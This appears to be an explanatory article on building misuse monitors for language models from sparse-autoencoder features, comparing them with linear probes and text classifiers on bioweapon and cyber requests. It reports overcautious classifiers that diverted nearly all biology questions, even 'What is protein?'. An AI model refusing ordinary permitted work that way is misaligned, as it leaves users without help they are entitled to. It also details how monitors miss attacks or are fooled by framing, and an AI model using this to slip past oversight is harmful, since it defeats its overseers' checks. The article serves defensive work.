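# Detecting biological and cyber misuse of language models with sparse-autoencoder features

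## What are dictionary features, and what must a misuse monitor do?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a language model as a short list of active features, drawn from a dictionary that may hold millions of them. People can interpret some of these features as concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, Arabic text or a security flaw in code. Misuse monitoring means checking what users ask of a language model and flagging misuse, such as requests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A monitor built on SAE features uses the model's internal activity as it runs, without changing the model.

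### Activations, directions and mixed neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token has a vector called an activation, which in a large model is a list of thousands of numbers. Monitors often read activations from the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output.

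Interpreting this activity one neuron at a time works badly. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A monitor that used such a neuron to detect one of these would also flag the other three.

One explanation combines two hypotheses described in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so a text about the concept pushes the activation along that direction. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions can hold only d directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap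 between these directions causes little interference as long as few concepts are present at once.

Even without superposition, a model can also achieve a lower loss when a neuron responds to more than one situation. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so ordinary training favours the mixed neuron.

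### How a sparse autoencoder works

Write h for an activation with d numbers. The encoder turns h into a much longer vector z, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from z:

z = s(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and s is a rule that sets most entries of z to zero. (Engineers call s an "activation function", a separate use of the word.) Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, meaning how much of its direction goes into the rebuilt activation. Training makes the following loss small over a large sample of activations:

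L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Ω(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activation the SAE fails to rebuild. The second penalizes the use of features, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Training uses no human labels, so nobody chooses the concepts in advance.

The rule s decides which features count as present. Suppose four features have raw scores of 3.0, 0.9, 0.2 and −1.5 for some token. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero and keeps the other three. TopK keeps only the k largest scores, so with k = 1 it keeps only 3.0. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold. If every threshold is 0.5, it leaves 3.0 and 0.9 unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

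ReLU normally goes with an L1 penalty, in which Ω(z) is the sum of the strengths. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that a feature's raw score is often slightly positive when its concept is absent, and ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering the offset removes them but makes every genuine strength too small, and the L1 penalty shrinks the strengths as well. JumpReLU separates detecting a feature from measuring its strength. Its L0 penalty counts the active features regardless of their strength. TopK needs no penalty because its rule fixes the count. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) had already found TopK better than ReLU. On activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU rebuilt the original at least as faithfully as TopK at equal sparsity.

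Under TopK, a monitored feature can drop to zero merely because other features scored higher on the same token. The OpenAI paper *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) therefore trained its SAE with TopK (k = 64) and then replaced TopK with JumpReLU, using one shared threshold, so each feature could be computed without the others.

An SAE rebuilds the activation entirely from h, so the reconstruction cannot hold more information about the text than h does, and in practice it holds less. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give this as one reason why SAEs do poorly at detecting concepts specified in advance, which is largely what misuse monitoring requires. The loss can be large. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Fewer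 than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

An inactive feature is also weak evidence that its concept is absent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives two reasons. A dictionary may split a concept among several features, or a specialised feature may absorb a broader one, leaving the broader feature at zero where a reader would expect it to be active.

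### The safety-relevant features of 2024

Much of the interest in using SAE features to detect misuse comes from what Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. They reported one feature each for biological weapons development, scam emails, security vulnerabilities in code and backdoors (hidden ways into a system). They found the vulnerability feature by fitting a linear classifier to feature strengths on a small set of secure and insecure code, which is close to how one would build a misuse monitor.

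These features should not be surprising, since a model trained on a wide range of text will have been exposed to these subjects. The paper states that it "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety". The researchers were more interested in when the features activate.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* tested whether a concept is present when its feature fires by having Claude 3 Opus rate roughly 1,000 activations for each of four easily interpreted features. Strong activations matched the proposed meaning, and weak ones did so less reliably. How reliably a feature fires when its concept is present was harder to measure. In a monitor, a feature that fires when its concept is absent produces false alarms, and one that fails to fire when the concept is present misses attacks. Detecting a topic also doesn't establish intent. The passages that most strongly activated the biological-weapons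 feature included general descriptions of the threat, of the sort a public-health agency might publish.

### Reading a feature and changing it

Templeton and colleagues also edited features. When they "clamped" the vulnerability feature to five times its highest observed strength, the model wrote code with a memory bug that it did not otherwise produce. Editing replaces z with a chosen z′ and passes a new activation, h′ = h + W_dec(z′ − z), to the rest of the model. Monitoring only involves computing and inspecting z, so h stays unchanged.

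Editing a model through a feature and flagging misuse with it require different evidence. An edit works only if the feature influences what the model does next. A flag needs only correlation because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, a useful predictor need not be a variable that the model itself uses. A feature can therefore make a good alarm even if editing it fails, and a successful edit is little evidence that it will. Monitoring also spares harmless users the side effects of an altered model, though it can still flag them wrongly.

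### Misuse queries and their harmless twins

A misuse query is a request whose answer would give practical help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, or to break into, damage or steal from computer systems without permission. The subject of a request rarely determines whether it is misuse. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) treat purely defensive work, such as writing patches, as always harmless and credential theft as always harmful. They treat penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weak points) and network scanning as harmful only when the purpose is malicious. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a request to carry out an attack can have defensive value, since defenders attack their own systems to test them.

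Three cybersecurity experts agreed on 150 requests for *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026): 50 benign, 50 high-risk, and 50 ambiguous ones that were dual-use or left out the authorisation, the target or the context. When a request leaves out such facts, a monitor cannot recover them from it, however good its features are. Even clearer cases are hard to tell apart. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) observe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that harmful cyber prompts closely resemble common defensive prompts and somewhat resemble ordinary coding requests, which are even more common.

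Biology has the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the examples of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen they want to stop, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which began with toxic components of snake venom. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it sent nearly all biology queries to a less capable model instead. Its classifiers had a wide "safety margin", meaning that they caught very probably benign requests as a precaution. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch. After rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, Anthropic measured about 85% fewer such switches in its tests.

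### Linear probes and text classifiers

A linear probe is one simpler alternative to SAE features for flagging misuse. It is a logistic regression trained directly on the model's activations, h. It computes p = σ(w · h + b), where w is a learned direction, b is an offset, and σ is a function that squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1. Training on labelled harmful and harmless requests finds the direction that best separates them. The model computes h anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Kramár and colleagues average a linear probe's output over all the tokens of a prompt, while Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, score each token, so the probe can raise an alarm partway through a reply. A feature classifier replaces h with the feature strengths z, pooled over the tokens of a text. Each of its weights then belongs to a feature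 that a person can try to name, whereas the probe's w is a single unlabelled direction.

A text classifier is a separate model that reads the request, the reply or both. It may be a general language model given written instructions or a smaller model trained for the task. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "exchange classifier" for one that judges a reply in light of its request. A text classifier doesn't need access to the monitored model's activations, but it has to process the text itself. Kramár and colleagues estimate that using a comparably capable model to check every interaction could double the cost of the service.

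### Measuring a monitor

Most monitors score each request and flag those above a threshold the operator picks. The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and the ROC curve plots one against the other as the threshold changes. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

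AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but a monitor with a high AUROC can still be useless. Suppose that 1% of harmless requests score above every harmful request, and the other 99% score below all of them. The AUROC is 0.99, but the monitor catches no harmful requests at any threshold that flags fewer than 1% of harmless ones.

All these figures depend on the test data. Out-of-distribution data differ in kind from the training data, as long documents differ from short prompts. Testing on such data matters because a classifier can learn a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training set but has nothing to do with harm. If every hazardous training example were an exam question and every harmless one a casual message, a classifier that only detected exam questions would get a perfect score, and more test data from the same source would not reveal the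 problem.

### Why rarity makes monitoring hard

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are hazardous. A monitor that catches 90% of hazardous requests and has a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag 9 hazardous requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

The general formula, which *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses for monitors of language models, gives the precision, the share of flags that are correct:

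precision = π·D / (π·D + (1 − π)·F)

Here π is the share of requests that are hazardous, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate. With π this small, F decides almost everything. Perfect detection would add one true alarm to the nine and leave the thousand false ones in place. Cutting false positives helps far more:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
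|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes this problem in computer security. It assumes a site with 1,000,000 log records a day, about 20 of them traces of an intrusion. Even if a detector flagged all of those traces, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would leave only about 2% of alarms real. For two thirds of alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.001%. Axelsson expected a security officer who faced mostly false alarms to learn to ignore every alarm.

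Rates this low are hard to measure. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, found no false flags in three categories of harm, but each category had only 115 to 118 harmless English cases, so the result was compatible with a false-positive rate of 3.2%. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless requests without a single false flag. The measured rate also depends on which harmless requests the tester uses. Alfano and colleagues set their threshold to flag at most 5% of benign examples, which would be far too high for ordinary traffic, but they had chosen those examples to be difficult.

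Deployed systems can reach the necessary range. Cunningham and colleagues report that their combination of probes and text classifiers flagged 0.05% of production traffic, against 0.38% for an earlier system. The harm from a false flag depends on what it triggers. A refusal denies the user an answer, whereas sending the exchange to a slower, more accurate classifier only uses some computing time, so many more false flags are acceptable from a lightweight first monitor that does only the latter.

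## How is a classifier built from features?

Building a feature classifier takes a language model, an SAE trained on one of its layers, and two sets of labelled text, one harmful and one harmless. The model and the SAE stay fixed, and only the last stage, a logistic regression that may have fewer than twenty inputs, is trained on the labels. The usual method comes mostly from two groups. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic built classifiers for bioweapons prompts and pooled each feature over the whole prompt. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested a simple feature-selection rule on 113 classification tasks.

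### From text to one number per feature

The developer first chooses a layer of the model. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues used the middle of the model. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (*Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, 2025) got their most reliable results at layer 20 of the 42 in Google's Gemma 2 9B. Tillman and Mossing (*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*) got their best results about three quarters of the way through GPT-4o. In practice, the choice also depends on which layers have SAEs available. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (*Gemma Scope*, 2024) published SAEs for every layer of the base version of Gemma 2 9B, but for only three layers of its chat version.

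The text then runs through the model, and the SAE's encoder processes the activation of each token separately. For feature i at token t, with JumpReLU as the rule:

a_{t,i} = e_i · h_t + b_i

z_{t,i} = a_{t,i} if a_{t,i} > θ_i, and 0 otherwise

Here e_i is row i of the encoder matrix W_enc, b_i is the feature's offset, and θ_i is its threshold. The classifier doesn't use the decoder because it doesn't need the reconstructed activation.

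A request of 200 tokens and a dictionary of 131,072 features produce a table of about 26 million strengths, nearly all of them zero. Pooling reduces this to one number per feature. Max-pooling keeps the highest:

u_i = max over t of z_{t,i}

The simplest alternative is to keep only the feature strengths at the last token. Another option is to average the strengths over tokens. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead added them up in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*.

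A monitor should leave the markers for the start and end of a text, and any padding, out of the pool. Lieberum and colleagues excluded these tokens when training their SAEs. The feature strengths that such an SAE produces on them mean little, and with max-pooling a single extreme value is enough to spoil a feature's pooled value.

### Selecting features and fitting the weights

Fitting a classifier to the whole dictionary is slow, and with 2,000 training texts and 131,072 inputs, some features will track the label by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore rank the features by how much their average strength differs between the classes:

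Δ_i = | (mean of u_i over harmful texts) − (mean of u_i over harmless texts) |

The classifier uses the k features with the largest Δ_i. Kantamneni and colleagues used 16 for a classifier that was easy to read and 128 for accuracy. Tillman and Mossing used 1,000 out of about 512,000, though accuracy depended little on the number. For detecting harassment, ten features were competitive when there was plenty of training data. Tillman and Mossing pool each feature's activations across tokens before ranking the features, so a feature that fires strongly on one token of each harmful text still ranks high.

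Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) acknowledge in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that the rule has a weakness, because features differ in scale. A feature that averages 40 on harmful texts and 37 on harmless ones has a Δ of 3. It outranks a feature that averages 1 on harmful texts and never fires on harmless ones, even though the second might separate the classes perfectly. Dividing each feature's Δ by its typical strength corrects this. Tyagi and Heimersheim say the correction helps when k is below about 32 and is unnecessary for larger k, because the good features are then selected anyway.

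*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids the problem by ranking features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a feature fired, regardless of how strongly, reduces uncertainty about the label. Smith and colleagues instead chose features with a penalised regression, then refitted the regression on those features without the penalty. Their results were similar to those from the difference in means, so the choice of rule probably matters less than it might seem.

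The classifier is a logistic regression on the k pooled strengths:

p = σ(β_0 + Σ β_i u_i)

Training chooses the weights β_i and the bias β_0 to minimise

−Σ_j c_j [ y_j ln p_j + (1 − y_j) ln(1 − p_j) ] + α Σ_i |β_i|

where y_j is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one, and c_j lets one class count for more than the other. The last term is the L1 penalty. It pulls every weight towards zero with the same force however small the weight already is, so many weights reach exactly zero and their features drop out. Linear probes on raw activations usually have an L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights. Its pull fades as a weight shrinks, so few weights vanish.

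Researchers choose the size of the penalty, α, by testing different values on held-out data. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which uses this recipe, tries 11 values, keeps the one with the best AUROC on a fifth of the training set, and then refits on the whole set. Tillman and Mossing saw no difference in accuracy between L1 and L2 penalties on SAE features. The main advantage of L1 is that it leaves fewer features to read and compute.

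The class weights c_j matter because harmful examples are scarcer than harmless ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim compared balanced training sets with imbalanced ones, weighting the loss to compensate. On spam detection with one to ten positive examples, adding 1,750 negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 over a balanced set. Spam is much easier to recognise than misuse, so the size of the gain may differ for misuse detection.

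### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has three features: "dangerous pathogen" with a weight of 1.2, "public-health question" with −1.0, and "hazardous procedure" with 2.0. The bias is −3.0. A request about carrying out something hazardous with a pathogen has pooled strengths of (2.0, 0, 1.5), so its score is

1.2 × 2.0 − 1.0 × 0 + 2.0 × 1.5 − 3.0 = 2.4

and σ(2.4) is about 0.92. Four requests compare as follows:

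| Request | Dangerous pathogen | Public-health question | Hazardous procedure | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous procedure with a pathogen | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.92 |
| Public-health question about a pathogen | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.6 | 0.17 |
| Hazardous procedure, framed as public health | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| Hazardous procedure, no pathogen | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

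The pathogen feature is equally strong in the first two requests, so the difference in their scores comes from the other features. Because pooling discards position, a long document that mentions a pathogen near the start and an unrelated hazardous procedure near the end would get the same score as the first request, 0.92.

The probability of 0.92 assumes that harmful and harmless requests are equally common, as they are in a balanced or reweighted training set. Under that assumption, a score of 2.4 means the odds that a request is harmful are e^2.4, or about 11 to 1. If only 10 in a million real requests are harmful, the odds shrink by a factor of about 100,000, and the probability falls to roughly 1 in 9,000. Even this estimate assumes that real traffic otherwise resembles the training data.

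A developer should therefore set the threshold using harmless traffic that played no part in training, rather than flag everything above 0.5. They score a large sample of this traffic and choose the threshold so that only a tolerable share of the scores exceeds it. For a false-positive rate of 0.1% on 100,000 harmless requests, the threshold is the score that 100 of them exceed. If that score were 3.0, the monitor would miss even the first request in the table. Harmful examples don't affect the threshold, but the developer needs them to measure how many attacks the monitor catches.

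### Simpler and richer versions

The smallest classifier uses one feature. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, OpenAI's researchers fitted a two-parameter logistic regression to every feature in the dictionary for each of 61 classification tasks, and kept the best feature for each task. Such a monitor is easy to understand, but it works only if the dictionary happens to contain a feature for the whole concept. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent, no single feature could fit even the training set, and they needed about 20 features to fit it.

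A decision tree replaces the weighted sum with a series of yes-or-no tests. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues drew one of depth two for bioweapons prompts. It used three features, one for dangerous pathogens and two for hazardous steps, with cut-offs so close to zero that each test in effect checked whether the feature had fired. A tree this small is easy to check by hand, but it can give at most four scores, one for each leaf, so an operator who wants a false-positive rate of 0.1% may find that no threshold comes close. The researchers used trees of depth five for their measurements, and these still did worse than logistic regression.

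Gallifant and colleagues dropped the ranking step. They summed each feature over the text, set the sum to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and gave the classifier every feature in the dictionary. This worked about as well as their more laborious ways of selecting features. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried converting feature strengths to ones and zeros and found no significant benefit.

Another version also uses the residual r = h − ĥ, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues first trained a logistic regression on r alone, then added its output probability to the feature classifier's inputs and refitted that classifier. Where features had done worse than raw activations, this eliminated the difference. However, the extra input has no readable meaning, and computing ĥ requires every active feature, so the monitor can't save work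 by computing only a few.

Surprisingly, the residual alone did about as well as the features or the raw activations. The researchers did not investigate why, but they suggest that the L1 penalty in their SAE shrank the features' strengths, which left part of each feature in the residual. If so, the residual contains a weak copy of the activation as well as the information the dictionary doesn't capture.

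### Formatting and the SAE's training data

A feature classifier depends on three datasets: the language model's training data, the SAE's training data, and the classifier's labelled examples. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found that all three must be consistent in whether they include the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. When the language model had been trained with these markers, adding them to the classifier's examples improved the results. An SAE trained without chat data has no examples from which to learn features specific to chats.

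Later work supports including chat data in an SAE's training. Tillman and Mossing trained their SAE on 136 billion tokens of general text and then on 7.7 billion tokens of chat-formatted conversations. Smith and colleagues got disappointing results from SAEs trained on a chat model's activations, and noticed that the training text consisted of ordinary documents formatted as user prompts, with no replies from the model. Further training on real exchanges improved the SAEs about as much as training from scratch on chat data, so starting over was unnecessary.

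There is weaker evidence that the SAE also needs training data rich in the subject. A rare concept contributes little to the reconstruction loss, so an SAE trained on general text may never learn a feature for it. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues included extra synthetic biology text in their SAE's training data, and their classifiers improved on every test set except the one written by people. That exception weakens the result, since real requests come from people. Tillman and Mossing used no task-specific data for their SAE, and their classifiers still worked well. Smith and colleagues found that adding the classifier's prompts to the SAE's training data made no significant difference.

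Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs gave better classifiers when they allowed more features to be active on each token, while the size of the dictionary had little effect.

### Last token or strongest token

The last token's activation often summarises a request imperfectly, although in most language models it can carry information about everything before it. A feature for a pathogen may be active on the pathogen's name but zero by the final question mark. In the worked example, if all three features were zero at the last token, the score would be −3.0 and the probability 0.05. A classifier trained on last tokens would have different weights, but a feature that is zero there adds nothing to the score, whatever its weight.

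Max-pooling fixes this by giving the classifier more active features per prompt, roughly 100 times as many in the Anthropic experiments. It did better than the last token on all the synthetic test sets but worse on the prompts written by people. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues aren't sure why, but think that so many inputs may have let the classifier overfit to quirks of the synthetic data.

In other studies, the benefit of max-pooling also depends on the task. Tillman and Mossing found it crucial for features in general but harmful for judging the sentiment of film reviews, where the last token probably holds most of the signal. Smith and colleagues found it only slightly better than reading the token that marks the end of the user's turn. They suspect that the model had already gathered the evidence of harmful intent at that token.

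Another drawback of taking the maximum is that it tends to rise with text length, because adding tokens can never lower it. Suppose a feature fires by mistake on one token in 1,000, independently each time. The chance that it fires somewhere in a text of T tokens is 1 − 0.999^T, which is about 5% for 50 tokens and 63% for 1,000. A threshold set on short questions would therefore produce too many false alarms on long documents. Splitting the text into fixed-length pieces and calibrating the threshold on pieces of that length keeps the false-alarm rate per piece steady.

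Max-pooling makes sense for features because a feature is zero when its concept is absent and higher when the concept is more strongly present, so the maximum is the concept's peak strength in the text. The individual numbers in a raw activation can't be read this way, because a concept is a direction across many of them and may raise some while lowering others.

Taking the maximum of each coordinate across tokens before scoring can hide a harmful token. Suppose harm corresponds to the direction (1, −1), and two tokens have the activations (3, −3) and (−2, 4). The first token scores 3 + 3 = 6, which is clearly harmful, and the second scores −2 − 4 = −6. The coordinate-wise maximum is (3, 4), which is the activation of neither token and scores only 3 − 4 = −1, so the score no longer reflects the harmful token. Scoring each token first and then taking the maximum would have kept the 6.

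Kantamneni and colleagues found that pooling raw coordinates works poorly, and Tillman and Mossing found that it lowered accuracy. However, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported that pooling helped with raw activations on their synthetic data. These experiments used different models, SAEs and data. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend holding such factors fixed while varying the pooling.

A better way to pool raw activations is the attention probe, which has two learned vectors, q and v:

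score = Σ_t softmax_t(h_t · q) × (h_t · v)

The softmax turns the values h_t · q into positive weights that add up to 1 over the tokens. The vector q determines how much each token counts, and v determines how strongly each token suggests harm. Both vectors use directions rather than single coordinates, so the mixing of coordinates is not a problem. A fair judgment of SAEs has to consider that some of the apparent benefit of features could come from looking at every token, which raw activations also allow.

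### The cost of running it

An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, and one of the larger dictionaries in *Gemma Scope* has 2^17, or 131,072, features. Each feature requires a dot product with the whole activation, so encoding one token takes

131,072 × 3,584 ≈ 470 million multiplications.

The model has about 8.3 billion parameters outside its embedding table, according to Google's report *Gemma 2* (2024), and each takes part in roughly one multiplication per token. The full encoder therefore adds nearly 6% to the model's computation. The encoder's weights also take up almost a gigabyte of memory at two bytes each.

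A finished monitor needs only the features with non-zero weights. If there are 20 of them and each can be computed alone, the cost is

20 × 3,584 = 71,680 multiplications per token,

about 6,500 times fewer, and the weights fit in about 140 kilobytes. A linear probe scored at every token takes 3,584, so the monitor costs about as much as 20 probes. Even with 1,000 features it would add only about 0.04% to the model's work. The full dictionary is necessary during development, when nobody yet knows which features will matter.

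### Why TopK stands in the way

How much of the encoder a classifier has to compute depends on the rule that decides whether a feature is active. JumpReLU compares a feature's score a_i only with that feature's own threshold, and a_i depends only on row i of the encoder, so the other 131,071 rows aren't needed. TopK ranks the score against all the others, so it requires every row.

If k is 2, only the two highest-scoring features on each token stay active. Say a monitored feature scores 1.5 on each of two tokens. On the first token, the highest-scoring other features score 1.9 and 0.8, so the monitored feature ranks second and stays active. On the second token, they score 2.0 and 1.8, so it ranks third and is set to zero, even though its own score has not changed. With a fixed threshold of 1.0, its strength would be 1.5 on both tokens.

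The scores on either side of the cut-off are often this close. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on the small model GPT-2 and measured the gap between the lowest score kept and the highest score dropped. The gap was below 0.01 in 10% of examples with k = 32, and in 54% with k = 128. Rarely active features tended to lie nearest the cut-off. Misuse features are likely to be among them, because most text has nothing to do with misuse.

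Tillman and Mossing remove this competition by switching from TopK to JumpReLU. They set the shared threshold so that an average of 64 features per token would exceed it, the same average as in training. That is about one in 8,000 features in a dictionary of about 512,000. Some tokens can now have more than 64 active features and others fewer.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) makes the same step a standard part of a later design. Training keeps only the n × k highest feature strengths across a batch of n activations. The result for one activation therefore depends on the others in its batch, which would be unsuitable for a monitor. After training, the method instead applies a fixed JumpReLU threshold, calculated by averaging the smallest positive strength kept in each of several batches.

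A shared threshold is cruder than the separate ones that JumpReLU SAEs learn, because a feature whose scores are always low may never reach it. This may matter little for classification, since accuracy hardly changed when Tillman and Mossing max-pooled the raw scores a_i without applying any rule. Raw scores can also be computed one feature at a time, but a raw score of zero no longer means that the feature is absent.

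Not every working system avoids computing the whole dictionary. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a feature classifier that finds personal data in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. It labels individual tokens with a random forest (many decision trees whose predictions are combined) instead of logistic regression. Its SAE still uses a form of TopK in operation, which keeps only the strongest feature activations across all the tokens of a passage, so it must compute every feature. With 32,768 features and activations of 4,096 numbers, that takes about 134 million multiplications per token. The features come from Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model that runs alongside the one answering the user, and running this second model takes far more computation than running the encoder.

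## How well do features detect biological misuse?

The main evidence is an experiment that Bricken, Marcus and colleagues published in October 2024. They presented it as preliminary work "rather than a mature paper". Features matched or slightly beat raw activations on synthetic prompts about bioweapons, but raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people. In 2026, other researchers applied SAEs to protein and DNA models, where the aim is to detect hazardous sequences instead of hazardous questions.

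### The 2024 experiment

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues wanted a classifier that could supplement other defences, such as fine-tuning and system prompts (standing instructions to a model). They hoped it would fail on different requests from those defences. If two defences each miss 10% of harmful requests, only 1% get past both when the failures are independent, but 10% do when both miss the same requests. The experiment tested the classifiers on their own, so it doesn't show how much their failures overlap with those of other defences.

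The researchers used Claude 3 Sonnet, for which they trained an SAE with one million features, and an 18-layer language model from earlier interpretability research. They oversampled biology text when training the SAEs, and one SAE's training mix was 90% biology.

The classifiers were trained on synthetic prompts, which are generated for the purpose rather than collected from users, and tested on several other synthetic sets and one set written by people. One synthetic set resembled the training prompts and was used to choose how strongly to penalize the classifier's weights. For Claude 3 Sonnet, a different synthetic set was used instead, so one of the Sonnet scores comes from data that had already helped to tune the classifier.

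| Model | Synthetic prompts | Prompts written by people |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | Max-pooled features equal to raw activations or slightly better | Last token better than max-pooling |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Max-pooled features best | Raw activations slightly better than features |

The differences were mostly small, but features had a larger lead on a synthetic set translated into other languages and encodings, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90.

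Even the small lead on ordinary synthetic prompts may come from extra training text rather than the features themselves. The SAE learned from a large amount of unlabelled biology text, whereas the linear probe learned only from the labelled prompts. A fairer comparison would let the probe use the extra text too, for instance by having a language model label it.

AUROC also doesn't show how the two classifiers compare at the low false-positive rates a monitor needs. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) tested linear probes on conversations about chemical and biological weapons. Its improved probe raised AUROC from 0.974 to about 0.982, but at a 1% false-positive rate it raised the detection rate by about 36% relative to strong earlier probes. Classifiers trained on features and on raw activations could likewise have similar AUROCs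 but differ more in how much misuse they detect at a low false-positive rate, and either one could be better.

### Why the human-written prompts matter most

The human-written test set most closely resembles the inputs a deployed monitor would receive. Synthetic prompts may share patterns that real requests lack, such as complete sentences or an explicit statement of purpose, and a classifier can learn these as spurious correlations.

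If a classifier is overfitting to synthetic text, changes that raise its scores on synthetic prompts will not raise its scores on human prompts and may lower them. Two results fit this pattern. Max-pooling and adding more biology text to the SAE's training data both helped on synthetic prompts but not on human ones.

The penalty on the classifier's weights could contribute to the problem. Suppose that two features fire on every harmful training prompt and on no harmless one. "Stated malicious purpose" fires with a strength of 4, and "hazardous procedure" fires with a strength of 2. The classifier can raise the score of harmful prompts by 4 with a weight of 1 on the first feature or a weight of 2 on the second. An L1 penalty is smallest when the classifier uses only the first feature, because that takes the smaller weight. Someone who asks for the procedure without stating a malicious purpose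 then gets the same score as a harmless user.

An L2 penalty tends to spread the weight across features. The weights with the smallest penalty that still give a total of 4 are now 0.8 and 0.4 (4 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.4 = 4). The same request scores 0.8 higher than a harmless one, which may be enough to rank it correctly.

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues used an L1 penalty for the classifier trained on features and an L2 penalty for the one trained on raw activations. This difference may explain part of the raw classifier's lead on human prompts. Tillman and Mossing found no difference between the two penalties on SAE features, but they did not test classifiers trained on synthetic text on human text.

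Classifiers built on interpretable features can still overfit in this way. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examined classifiers for malicious prompts and found that SAE features were "also susceptible to dataset shortcuts". In the Anthropic experiment, one feature that counted toward a harmless classification fired on instructions for formatting academic papers.

Overfitting could explain the gap, but the human prompts may also have covered different subjects or been harder to classify. A single test set can't distinguish between these explanations. It would help to train both classifiers on human-written prompts and test them on prompts written by other people. If the feature-based classifier then performed as well as the other one, the synthetic training data would be the likely cause of the gap.

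### What the trees and residuals add

Features had a clearer advantage over raw activations in decision trees, probably because a tree tests one input at a time. Suppose a prompt is harmful when two raw coordinates, x and y, add up to more than 1. A tree that can test only x or only y must approximate this boundary with many small steps, but with a feature that measures x + y, it needs only one test. A logistic regression can add the coordinates itself, so it gains less from a feature that combines them.

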